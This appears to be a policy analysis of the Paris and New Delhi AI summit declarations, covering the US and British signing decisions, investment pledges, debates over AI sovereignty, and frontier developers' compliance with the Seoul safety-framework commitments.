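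The declaration's phrase "security in AI systems" could mean protecting a model from hackers or protecting people from the model. A government that only wants to keep thieves away from its data centres can read it the first way, and one worried about biological weapons can read it the second way. Unlike the ministers' statement in Seoul, the declaration contains no examples to clarify which meaning is correct.

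The text lists industry-led measures before policy frameworks, which must be "appropriate" and help innovation. Governments do not promise to adopt any such frameworks, and they do not ask companies to test their models, publish the results or report accidents. The final phrase, about the public interest "throughout the AI's lifecycle", may be the most useful to campaigners. A model's lifecycle starts before its release, so a government could cite the phrase to support testing before release, though others would not have to accept that reading.

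In the third sentence, governments recognise the Trusted AI Commons and its guidance note, and call both voluntary.

Brookings reads the passage more generously, as a sign that safety still played a part in New Delhi. Its commentators point out that the Trump administration uses the words "secure" and "trustworthy" in its own AI policy. An American directive of April 2025 gives those words some practical effect, because it requires federal agencies to maintain strong safeguards for civil rights and privacy when they use AI. But it does not require frontier developers to disclose anything to India or Kenya.

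### When governments settled the text

EU papers show when much of the bargaining took place. On 15 January 2026 the secretariat of the Council of the European Union circulated a paper about the European Commission's plan to enter discussions on a declaration, ahead of a meeting of national officials a week later. The paper appears in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026). By 10 February the officials had a text marked "revised", the Council's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026).

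This revised text is almost identical to the final one. It leaves blanks for the number and names of the countries and has a few slips that were later corrected, such as "complimentarily" for "complementarity". It already includes all the platforms and all ten uses of "voluntary". According to an Austrian Parliament record, the secretariat then prepared the text for endorsement on 12 February. The leaders met on 19 February, so they had no part in settling the wording at the summit.

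The label "revised" implies at least one earlier version. None seems to be public, but the names the working groups used offer some clues about what changed.

| Name in the working groups or their documents | Name in the declaration |
|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | Secure and Trusted AI |
| AI Safety Commons | Trusted AI Commons |
| Guidance Note on AI Governance | "voluntary guidance note" |
| Inclusion | Access for Social Empowerment |

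The match in the second row is an inference. Singh and colleagues report that the working group proposed an AI Safety Commons, a shared repository for testing and evaluating AI in the Global South, and the Trusted AI Commons has much the same purpose. Each of the four changes removes a word that is also missing from the rest of the declaration, so the drafters were probably avoiding "safe", "safety", "governance" and "inclusion" on purpose. It is unclear whether another government insisted on this or India did it to attract more signatures. The United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign in Paris, endorsed this declaration.

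The EU announced on 20 February that it would endorse the declaration, and quoted its opening line about sharing AI's benefits (European Commission, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India*, 2026). Many people expected India to publish the text that day, a Friday, but it came out late on Saturday. The wording had been ready for over a week, so the delay probably had more to do with collecting endorsements than with drafting.

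### Who endorsed it

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters during the summit to expect at least 70 signatories, according to TIME. On 21 February there were 88, which he said comprised 86 countries and two international organisations, the EU and the UN's agriculture fund (IFAD), as reported in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined over the next three days, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 89 from partway through those days, including Bangladesh but not the other two. Colombia joined later, bringing the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs to 90 countries and two organisations.

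Most of the other published totals are counting errors. Singh and colleagues give "92 countries, the EU, and the IFAD" in one essay, which counts the two organisations twice. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) lists 89 countries and the EU, which was correct at the time except that it omits IFAD.

The list includes political adversaries such as Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba. Thirty-nine of the countries were not on the Paris list that Canada published in February 2025.

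However, seven countries on that earlier list did not endorse the New Delhi declaration: Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay and the Vatican. The African Union Commission did not endorse it either. They may not have got round to it, so a missing name doesn't prove that a government objected. Still, India presented its summit as a voice for the Global South, and neither Nigeria, Africa's most populous country, nor South Africa endorsed the declaration.

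### The investment pledges

Like France, India used the summit to attract money. Vaishnaw said he expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over the next two years. Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) gives a higher figure of over $250 billion for infrastructure, plus $20 billion for "deep-tech" companies, which build on new science or engineering.

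Two Indian conglomerates promised most of the money. Reliance Industries pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani pledged $100 billion by 2035 for data centres that run on renewable power. These pledges total $210 billion, but they run for much longer than two years, so Vaishnaw's figure can't simply be the sum of the pledges. In Paris, foreign investors had accounted for much of the total.

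The American companies promised less at the summit, though their technology is central to the plans. Fortune reported that OpenAI would be the first customer of a new data centre business at Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), and that the engineering company Larsen & Toubro would build what it calls India's largest AI factory with the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. The Indian government also set a target of 100,000 AI chips for its computing programme by the end of 2026.

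The data centres will need a lot of water and electricity. Singh and colleagues cite a forecast that Indian data centres will consume 358 billion litres of water in 2030, up from 150 billion in 2025. Most existing centres are in Mumbai, Hyderabad, Delhi, Bengaluru and Chennai, where water is already scarce. India signed the summit's principles on efficient AI, which favour careful use of resources but are voluntary. Singh and colleagues consider the lack of binding rules a significant gap.

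### Three ideas of AI sovereignty

Much of the talk in New Delhi was about AI sovereignty, a country's control over the AI it depends on. Everyone supported it, but *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), by the American think tank IAPS, explains that India, France and the United States meant different things by it.

For India it meant building its own capability. Indian companies launched their own models at the summit, and Modi insisted that data belongs to those who generate it. In one embarrassing moment, an Indian university presented a robotic dog as its own work, although the Chinese company Unitree had made it. In practice India does not try to make everything itself. Brookings praises its more modest strategy of using the country's existing digital public services and trying to make AI work in 22 languages.

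President Macron was more concerned about dependence on a few powerful companies. He praised India for choosing to develop small language models that can run on a smartphone, and said that India and Europe had both chosen independence. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said that every government and hospital that relies on AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign supplier could otherwise cut it off at any moment.

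The United States responded by encouraging other countries to buy American technology. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, defined real sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He argued that no country could be fully self-sufficient, because AI depends on too many complicated parts. His government offered to help partners build on American chips, cloud services and models while keeping sensitive data at home. It also announced loans and other finance, a "Tech Corps" of technical volunteers, and a scheme to include partner countries' own AI companies in the packages.

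Kratsios was right that self-sufficiency is out of reach for most countries. Researchers at Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies think so too, and recommend "managed interdependence" instead. A government would list what it depends on, fix the worst weaknesses, use several suppliers and insist on common standards so that it can switch between them. The American offer is weak on switching, since a country that takes its chips, cloud and models from the United States may own the equipment and still have trouble replacing the supplier.

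Europeans had recent reason to worry about that because Trump had tried to acquire Greenland, which belongs to Denmark. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Fortune that many of his American colleagues did not seem to understand how much this had changed. Yoshua Bengio thought countries could rely on a partner they trusted, but should prepare a "Plan B" if they had doubts.

India moved closer to the United States during the summit by joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips and the minerals used to make them. Tech Policy Press' *What the India AI Summit Leaders Declaration Means* argues that the declaration should be read carefully with this in mind, because India was calling for AI resources to be democratised while joining a group organised around one of the two countries that control most of them.

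China kept a lower profile than in Paris, perhaps because the summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday. Its delegation, led by a vice minister of science and technology, talked about open-source AI and cooperation on global governance, while Kratsios said that the US government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Both countries could endorse the declaration, which mentions sovereignty once, in a promise to respect it, and doesn't define it.

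## Why did the United States and Britain refuse to sign in Paris, then sign in New Delhi?

The United States probably refused to sign the Paris statement because the Trump administration disliked its language on the United Nations, inclusion and sustainability. India left all of that language out of the New Delhi declaration a year later, and the United States signed. Britain's reversal is harder to explain. Its ministers complained that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and avoided difficult questions about national security, but their government then signed the New Delhi declaration, which mentions neither subject.

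Both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, although it too mentioned inclusion, human rights and the UN's development goals. By the Paris summit, both had new governments. Labour had come to power in Britain in July 2024, and Donald Trump had returned to the White House three weeks before the leaders met.

### What Vance said in Paris

The United States gave no formal reason for refusing to sign. The closest it came was Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit on 11 February 2025. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes and did not mention the statement (*Remarks*, 2025).

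He began by telling the other leaders that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He then made four main points:

- American AI would remain the "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
- Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
- AI had to stay free from ideological bias and censorship.
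- AI policy should favour workers, because AI would make people more productive and would not replace them.

Much of the speech was about European law. Vance complained that the EU's Digital Services Act forced American companies to police "so-called misinformation", and that its privacy law, the GDPR, imposed heavy legal costs on small firms. He had heard that some foreign governments were considering "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and said the United States could not accept that.

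Vance also suspected that safety rules protect big companies from competition. He said that established firms often demanded the strictest regulation, and that politicians should ask who would benefit. This worry is reasonable, since a company with hundreds of lawyers can comply with rules that would put a start-up out of business, but it hardly applies to the Paris statement, which imposes no rules. The statement also made avoiding market concentration a priority, a concern Vance shared when he warned against "massive players" dominating AI.

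His remarks about ideology may explain more. He accused governments, businesses and non-profit organisations of pushing social agendas through AI, citing image generators that had shown George Washington as black. Someone with those concerns could easily read "inclusive" AI as a reference to American diversity policies. Many of the governments that signed probably used the word to mean that poor countries should have access to the technology.

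He warned other countries against "authoritarian regimes" that export cheap, subsidised equipment, and compared buying from them to chaining a nation to a master. He did not name China, which surprised some observers by signing the statement (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). The Americans signed alongside China in New Delhi, so China's signature was probably not their main objection in Paris.

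Vance told the audience that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", but he did not dismiss safety altogether. Near the end of his speech, he described holding a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette and compared AI to such weapons, which he said were dangerous in the wrong hands but tools for liberty in the right ones. He thought holding back would be the greater mistake. This did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", he added, "but focus matters".

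He never specified which concerns should stay. Elsewhere in the speech he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, and to stop adversaries from getting capabilities that "threaten all of our people". So he accepted that AI could be dangerous if an enemy had it. He did not address a system that escapes its makers' control or an American company that releases a dangerous model by mistake.

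Vance also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would help the industry grow. The American delegation took a harder position in New Delhi, where it rejected global governance entirely.

### What Washington reportedly wanted removed

The refusal was not very surprising. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the statement dated 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office, and questioned whether his administration would sign a text focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

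Later reports differ slightly on what the Americans objected to. Storyfa's *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration*, which appears to be a copy of a Times article, reports that the United States had pushed France to remove phrases about "inclusive" and "sustainable" AI. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge mentions an earlier Times story. According to that story, the Americans did not want the statement to refer to existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations.

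Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, apparently a repost of a Financial Times report, gives a third account. An official who was present for the talks, from a country that signed, said that language about multilateralism, or working through international bodies, had put the Americans off. The three accounts are compatible, but none quotes an American official on the wording.

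If Washington did make these demands, they had little effect. The leaked draft is almost identical to the final statement and has the final wording of the sentence about governance forums. The EU's copy from 7 February words that sentence differently, so more than one version was probably in circulation. The final text still mentions the UN and AI's use of energy. France would have struggled to remove "inclusive" and "sustainable", because both words were in the statement's title.

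The statement does not mention existential risk, but neither did the January draft. The French organisers probably needed no American persuasion to leave it out. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit preparations, had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

### Britain's official reasons

The same day, a spokesman for the prime minister said Britain had not signed because the declaration did not reflect its policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

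Lord Vallance gave the fullest parliamentary answer on 26 February, on behalf of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Vallance, 2025), he wrote that the government agreed with much of the declaration but felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". He did not answer the part of the question that asked whether Britain would suggest any amendments.

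In July, Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, repeated both reasons in nearly the same words when she wrote to a member of the House of Lords who had raised the matter (Twycross, 2025). She added that the government still intended to introduce AI legislation, which would have to fit "a broader global approach to AI security". Neither minister identified a sentence that Britain objected to or proposed a better one.

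The complaint about governance was fair. The governments that signed the Paris statement supported a UN dialogue and a scientific panel and promised to avoid duplication, but they did not settle which body should do what. The working group on governance had spent seven months on that problem without solving it.

The complaint about national security was also fair, up to a point. The statement contains nothing about biological weapons or attacks on computer networks. In the copy circulated by the Council of the European Union, a footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". That excludes military AI systems, but governments could still have discussed criminal misuse of commercial models, as Britain had persuaded them to do at Bletchley.

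The Unique Tokens article, however, cites a person close to the British government who suggested that the wording was "too restrictive", which is nearly the opposite of the official complaint that it was unclear and incomplete. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the statement the government disagreed with.

### Did Britain follow Washington?

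Many people suspected that Britain had simply followed the United States. The Storyfa article reports that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". *The Paris AI Summit*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, also attributes Britain's refusal partly to strategic alignment with the Americans. Downing Street's spokesman denied this, insisting, "This isn't about the US."

The timing makes the denial less convincing. American objections were already public on Monday 10 February, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told Politico that Britain was "in negotiations" over the text. He called the United States an "unignorable force". On Tuesday, after the refusal, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons or position", according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. That is hard to take literally given Monday's press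 coverage.

Yet Britain did not follow Washington on everything. The Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that it joined the coalition for environmentally sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity. The coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, according to the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025). If the Americans wanted AI's environmental effects left out of the main statement, joining a group devoted to those effects was unlikely to please them. It also means that Britain can't have objected much to the word "sustainable".

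Kyle was also willing to annoy Washington on matters of more substance. That same week he promised that Britain would not weaken its online safety rules to appease the Americans, and that it would go ahead with mandatory tests of AI models, including those of American companies. Those policies could cost American companies money, whereas the Paris statement could not. (In July, Twycross was still describing AI legislation as an "ambition".)

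The two explanations for the refusal are compatible. Herbie Bradley, who used to work at Britain's AI Safety Institute, made both points before the summit. He told Transformer that the draft contained nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. He also thought that signing would not serve the new American administration's interests, and that if it declined, Britain should "strongly consider" doing the same.

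The British government most likely refused because it had real complaints about a weak text and saw little reason to break with its most important ally by signing it. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who now runs an AI trade association, gave a commercial reason for staying close to the Americans. He thought Britain was right to do all it could to attract American investment, though he regretted that governments had not agreed on a text they could all sign.

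### The institutes drop the word "safety"

On the day of the refusal, the prime minister's spokesman said Britain would continue to support its AI Safety Institute. Within days the government renamed it the AI Security Institute, as CSIS reported. There were rumours at the Paris summit that the American institute would change its name too, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

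Britain's new word, "security", fits what the government had said about the Paris statement and still covers dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The American name, "standards and innovation", does not suggest danger at all. Neither name shows which tests the staff run, but both governments evidently thought "safety" no longer suited their purposes.

Ó hÉigeartaigh saw an opportunity in the narrower idea of security. Writing after Paris, he argued that Washington would find work on the most dangerous models easier to accept than broad regulation, because such work need not affect most companies. He wanted the British and American institutes to test frontier models together before release, and later to bring in allied countries. He also advised against turning India's summit into another Bletchley, since a meeting that tried to cover extreme risks, social harms and economic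 growth would probably achieve little on any of them.

### What India left out

The New Delhi declaration helps test both countries' explanations. A government that objected to particular parts of the Paris statement should have been more willing to sign a text without them. The table compares the Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, with the New Delhi declaration on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

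| Subject | Paris statement | New Delhi declaration |
|---|---|---|
| UN dialogue and scientific panel | Governments reaffirm their commitment to start both | Absent |
| Global governance | Better coordination of international governance is a priority | Absent; governments promise "shared understanding" that respects national sovereignty |
| Market concentration | Governments want to avoid it | Absent; they want AI resources to be more affordable |
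| Human rights | AI should be "human rights based" | Absent |
| Sustainability | In the title and among the priorities | Absent as a word; governments support "energy efficient" AI |
| International law | Part of a "global reflection" on AI | Absent; the charter on access respects "national laws" |
| Company promises | Governments "note" those made at earlier summits | Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |
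| National security | Absent | Absent; governments recognise the importance of "security in AI systems" |

The Paris statement allowed for national control. It said that countries "must have ownership of their transition strategies" and that open models should comply with each country's own rules. But it also supported the UN and coordination between governments. The New Delhi statement kept "international cooperation" in general terms and left out the institutions that might organise it.

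### Why the United States could sign

The New Delhi text omits almost everything the Americans reportedly disliked in Paris. The environment appears only in a passage about AI's demand for energy and natural resources, where the remedy is greater efficiency, which an administration that wants to build more data centres has no reason to oppose.

Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, described "climate or equity" as ideological obsessions that become excuses for bureaucracy and central control in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026). He also complained that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance had "a general atmosphere of fear". His government had reportedly wanted roughly these subjects left out of the Paris statement, and his public remarks are better evidence of that than the anonymous reports from Paris.

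He went on, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In his view, AI governance has to be local because it should serve the needs of particular people. He thought that a focus on "speculative risks" protected established companies and kept developing countries out of the AI economy. He approved of the summits' move from safety to action and then to impact, but wasn't sure that the new names were "much more than cosmetic".

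Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he thought fear had held back for decades. But France, which hosted the Paris summit, gets most of its electricity from nuclear plants and regulates their safety strictly, so the comparison supports his argument less than it seems to.

Kratsios's argument for local governance also has a gap. He said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them are outside the United States. Foreign governments can decide how their hospitals or schools use a model, but local rules will not get them the results of an American company's internal tests.

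Kratsios supported some regulation. He said that policy frameworks to "safeguard the public interest" were needed to earn people's trust, and that the administration was working with legislators on a national framework that would protect children, workers and intellectual property and prevent censorship. He preferred rules for particular uses and industries. Brookings points out that he called for frameworks at home in the same speech in which he rejected global governance.

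The declaration has strikingly similar language. Its signatories recognise the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks" that enable innovation and promote the public interest, and connect secure AI with trust. Kratsios's speech could not have been the source, because the same words were already in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026, before the summit began. American negotiators may have suggested them earlier, or India may have chosen words it expected Washington to like. The phrases are also common enough that the resemblance could be a coincidence.

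The New Delhi declaration doesn't ask anyone to accept global governance, so Kratsios could reject global governance and still sign. After the American refusal in Paris, some observers understandably did not expect a signature. Common Dreams, an American news site, quoted his rejection of global governance and concluded that the United States would apparently not be among the endorsers.

The change in wording may not have been the only reason the United States signed in New Delhi. It also had an interest in building better relations with India, and by then it had a clearer idea of what it wanted from these summits. One signature can't show how much each of these reasons mattered. Still, the new text removed the main reported objections, and no report suggests that Washington had to give up a position to sign.

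### What the Americans wanted from India

The American delegation was well suited to trade talks. Kratsios came with Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, and Sergio Gor, the ambassador to India, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

Kratsios reminded his audience that Trump had repealed the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", a set of limits on the export of AI chips. He said the framework had prevented exports and placed partners such as India in a "second tier". He now offered those partners the American "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system.

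The offer was called the American AI Exports Program. Besides the finance, the volunteers and the places for partners' own AI companies, the White House announced work on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. CAISI and its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, would help develop the standards.

The work on agents was the part of the package most closely related to safety. The White House wanted secure standards that would let different companies' products work together, and Kratsios wanted industry to lead. None of the announced measures would require an American developer to tell a foreign buyer about severe risks.

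During the summit, India also joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chips and minerals, and issued a bilateral statement with the United States. In Paris, Vance had warned countries against depending on authoritarian suppliers. A year later, his government was offering them an alternative that included financing.

These agreements explain much of why the Americans wanted the summit to go well. They had come to New Delhi to promote American technology and had little to gain by snubbing the host over a non-binding declaration. That doesn't mean India traded the declaration's wording for market access or membership of the alliance. The EU's draft shows only that the text was nearly complete by 10 February, and there is no public record of what the two governments said about it.

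Kratsios promised that the United States would work with local technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards". But if the exports programme succeeds, many countries will run their public services on American chips and models, and American technical standards will probably spread with them. That would also be a form of international rule-making, and the buying countries would have less say in it than they would at the UN.

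### Why Britain's signature is harder to explain

Britain's stated reasons for refusing in Paris do not explain its signature in New Delhi nearly as well. Ministers had wanted more about national security, but the new declaration contains no more on the subject than the old one. It omits the Paris footnote about civilian uses, but it does not mention military AI either. The phrase "security in AI systems" is closer to the terms Britain now uses, and officials may have welcomed it, but it hardly answers the "harder questions".

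Britain's objection about governance is easier to reconcile with signing in New Delhi. Britain had found the Paris statement unclear on global governance, and the New Delhi declaration never mentions the subject, so a diplomat could honestly say that India had removed the problem. But Britain had asked for more clarity, and a country that really wanted governments to settle who does what would have been more disappointed by the New Delhi declaration than by the Paris statement.

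Britain made the same choice as the United States at both summits, which is consistent with the idea that it follows Washington, but two decisions are weak evidence and the second has other possible explanations. Ninety countries eventually endorsed the New Delhi declaration, including every member of the G7, and it required so little of its signatories that refusing would have been harder to justify than signing. Vallance had also told Parliament that Britain would be "an active and eager participant" in future summits, and a second refusal would have looked strange from the country that had started the series.

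Britain's decision to sign in New Delhi weakens the national security explanation and makes it more likely that the American position influenced its refusal in Paris. It does not prove that Downing Street was lying. Governments often have both a reason they can defend in public and one they would rather not discuss, and Britain's complaints about the Paris text were mostly accurate. A case where only one of the two countries signed would be stronger evidence, but they made the same choice at both summits.

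### What refusing and signing changed

Neither decision had any legal effect. The Paris statement created no duties, and the work it described went ahead without the two governments. The UN started its dialogue, and American companies and charities helped pay for the Current AI foundation even though their government had not signed.

The refusals damaged the summit's claim to speak for the leading AI powers. At Bletchley, Britain had got both the United States and China to back the same text. In Paris, Macron got China's signature but not that of the United States, where most frontier developers are based. According to RUSI's commentary, several other countries from the Bletchley process had also refused by the end of the day. Saudi Arabia, for example, had signed at Bletchley but is not on Canada's published list of Paris signatories. It may just have been slow to sign, and it did sign in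 New Delhi.

Perhaps the refusal to sign in Paris had a larger effect on the next declaration. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's IT minister, told reporters that there was already "huge consensus" and that he was trying to maximise the number of signatories. After Paris, any host with that aim knew that mentioning the UN, governance, inclusion or sustainability might keep the Americans away, and India left out all four. Attracting the Americans is a plausible reason for the wording, but only an early draft or an account from the negotiators could confirm it.

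India gained the signatures of all the leading AI powers, and the United States gained a friendly setting to promote its exports. Neither the United States nor Britain had to change any policy. In the speech, Kratsios had urged countries not to join international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination. The declaration his government endorsed doesn't sacrifice self-determination, but it appears to be only symbolic.

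## What had frontier developers promised to publish by the Paris summit, and did they?

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Nine of the 20 signatories had done so when the summit opened on 10 February 2025, and three more followed within a week. The other eight had not published one by September 2026. Several of the companies that published frameworks have since weakened them, including their promises to stop work on a model they could not make safe enough.

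### The eight clauses

The full text, which AGORA archived, has eight numbered clauses. Companies were supposed to show in their frameworks how they would carry them out.

| Clause | What companies promised | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a frontier model's risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training | Whether outsiders do any of the testing |
| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain them and check whether a model has crossed them | Where the thresholds lie |
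| III | To explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds | Which safeguards they will use |
| IV | To set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold, and not to develop or deploy it if they cannot bring the risk back down | Who checks the company's judgement of the remaining risk |
| V | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | How much they will invest |
| VI | To follow clauses I to V and assign staff and resources to them | Who is responsible |
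| VII | To be open with the public about how they carry out clauses I to VI, with two exceptions | What falls under the exceptions |
| VIII | To explain how, "if at all", governments, researchers and the public take part | Whether anyone outside takes part |

Clauses I to IV work together. Suppose a company fears that its next model could help a beginner make a biological weapon. It decides in advance how much help would be intolerable (clause II) and tests the model (clause I). If the model gives too much help, the company adds safeguards, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers (clause III). If the risk is still above that threshold, the company must not release the model or, in extreme cases, develop it at all (clause IV).

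That was a lot for competing companies to promise, but each company sets its own thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on who should do this.

They also wrote that their approaches "may evolve" because the science was still developing, and promised to publish any changes and their reasons. That sentence covers all eight clauses, so a company could arguably loosen even clause IV and still comply with the pledge's wording if it publicly explained why.

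Alongside the eight clauses, the companies affirmed a list of "current best practices", including tests by outsiders, rewards for people who report flaws, and public reports on what each model can and cannot do.

### What other governments could expect to see

Under clause VII, companies may withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and revealing it would do harm out of proportion to the benefit to society. Each company decides for itself whether either exception applies.

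The exception for risk makes sense, because a detailed account of how a model helped testers with a pathogen could also help a terrorist. But a security ministry would most want to see that kind of account. Public information is therefore likely to be vaguest about the most severe risks.

Companies "should still share" what they withhold from the public with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". "Should" is weaker than the "will" that introduces the clauses, and "as appropriate" weakens it further. The companies did not define "trusted actors".

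Governments other than a developer's home government are assured access only to public information. Even Britain and South Korea, which announced the commitments, gained no right to unpublished details about OpenAI or Anthropic.

Home governments could not count on hearing everything either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit organisation and a panel of experts grade AI companies, covers what developers promise to tell governments about dangerous incidents and capabilities. OpenAI answered in the survey for the index that it had no written requirement to notify any external body. (New laws now require some reports whatever a company's own policy is.)

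Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information with one another about security flaws, threats and worrying capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all four belong. In February 2026 the forum confirmed that members had shared such information, but did not reveal which companies had done so or what kinds of incidents they had reported. On some subjects, these companies may be telling their competitors more than they tell most governments.

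### Who met the deadline

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, collected and dated the public versions of every published framework. The table combines those dates with a list of companies without a framework, taken from the December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models and first proposed such frameworks in 2023.

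| When the first version appeared | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul commitments | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (17 May 2024) |
| Between Seoul and Paris | Naver (17 June 2024), Magic (2 July 2024), Meta (3 February 2025), G42 (6 February), Microsoft (8 February), Amazon (9 February) |
| During the Paris summit | xAI (10 February, marked as a draft), Cohere (11 February) |
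| After the summit | Nvidia (17 February) |
| Something less than a framework | IBM, Samsung |
| Never | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Nine companies clearly met the deadline. The total rises to eleven if "by the summit" includes its last day and xAI's draft counts. xAI did not publish a final version until August 2025.

Three of the nine companies that published on time had done so before signing the Seoul commitments, so the commitments can explain at most six of the frameworks. Four of those six came out in the week before the Paris summit. The deadline probably prompted companies that were already willing to publish, since it is hard to see why else four would have finished that week.

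IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

The number of companies with a framework has not changed since Nvidia published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) included twelve in March 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gave "at least 12" in November, and Zhu found twelve in September 2026. In February 2026, IAPS wrote that the Seoul commitments had had limited practical impact, partly because several signatories still had no framework.

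All eight companies had signed a promise to publish a document by a certain date. Some might argue that they had nothing to report because the commitments apply only to frontier models, but that is a poor excuse, especially for Mistral and Zhipu, which have continued to release large general-purpose models. Both still lacked a framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, hasn't published how it would handle a dangerous model, although its chief executive has signed a public call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

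The lack of published frameworks from Chinese companies was particularly disappointing. The organisers had approached several of these companies before the Seoul summit, but only Zhipu signed there. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, hoped that others would sign in Paris and publish frameworks. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the list, but none of the three Chinese signatories had published anything by November 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies had signed a domestic pledge in December 2024, which resembles the Seoul pledge on testing and transparency but puts much less emphasis on red lines.

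### Nobody in Paris called the companies to account

The governments noted the commitments in the Paris statement, but none appears to have publicly named a company that was late. If France had named any, it would have had to include Mistral, its best-known AI company.

The commitments also contained no reporting procedure, no reviewer to check compliance and no penalty, so the British and South Korean governments could announce them in Seoul without taking on any duty to follow up.

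Campaigners checked compliance instead. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN agency for digital technology, mentions a tracker that a civil society group released after the deadline. That group, the American watchdog the Midas Project (2025), graded the 16 original signatories. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic. It found that ten had not fully met the commitment. These included Meta, which had published a framework on time, so the Midas Project was evidently judging the contents as well as the dates.

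### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known dispute about compliance began six weeks after the summit. On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported in April that Google had not answered questions about whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. Google had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini.

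Google published a short model card about a month after the release. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter to the head of Google DeepMind, accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) lists 63 signatories, while Nolan's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (2025) gives 60. The signatories include MPs, but many sit in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and they signed as individuals, not on behalf of Parliament.

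The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, even if the company calls it "experimental". They also wanted a timetable for future safety reports and the names of the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model.

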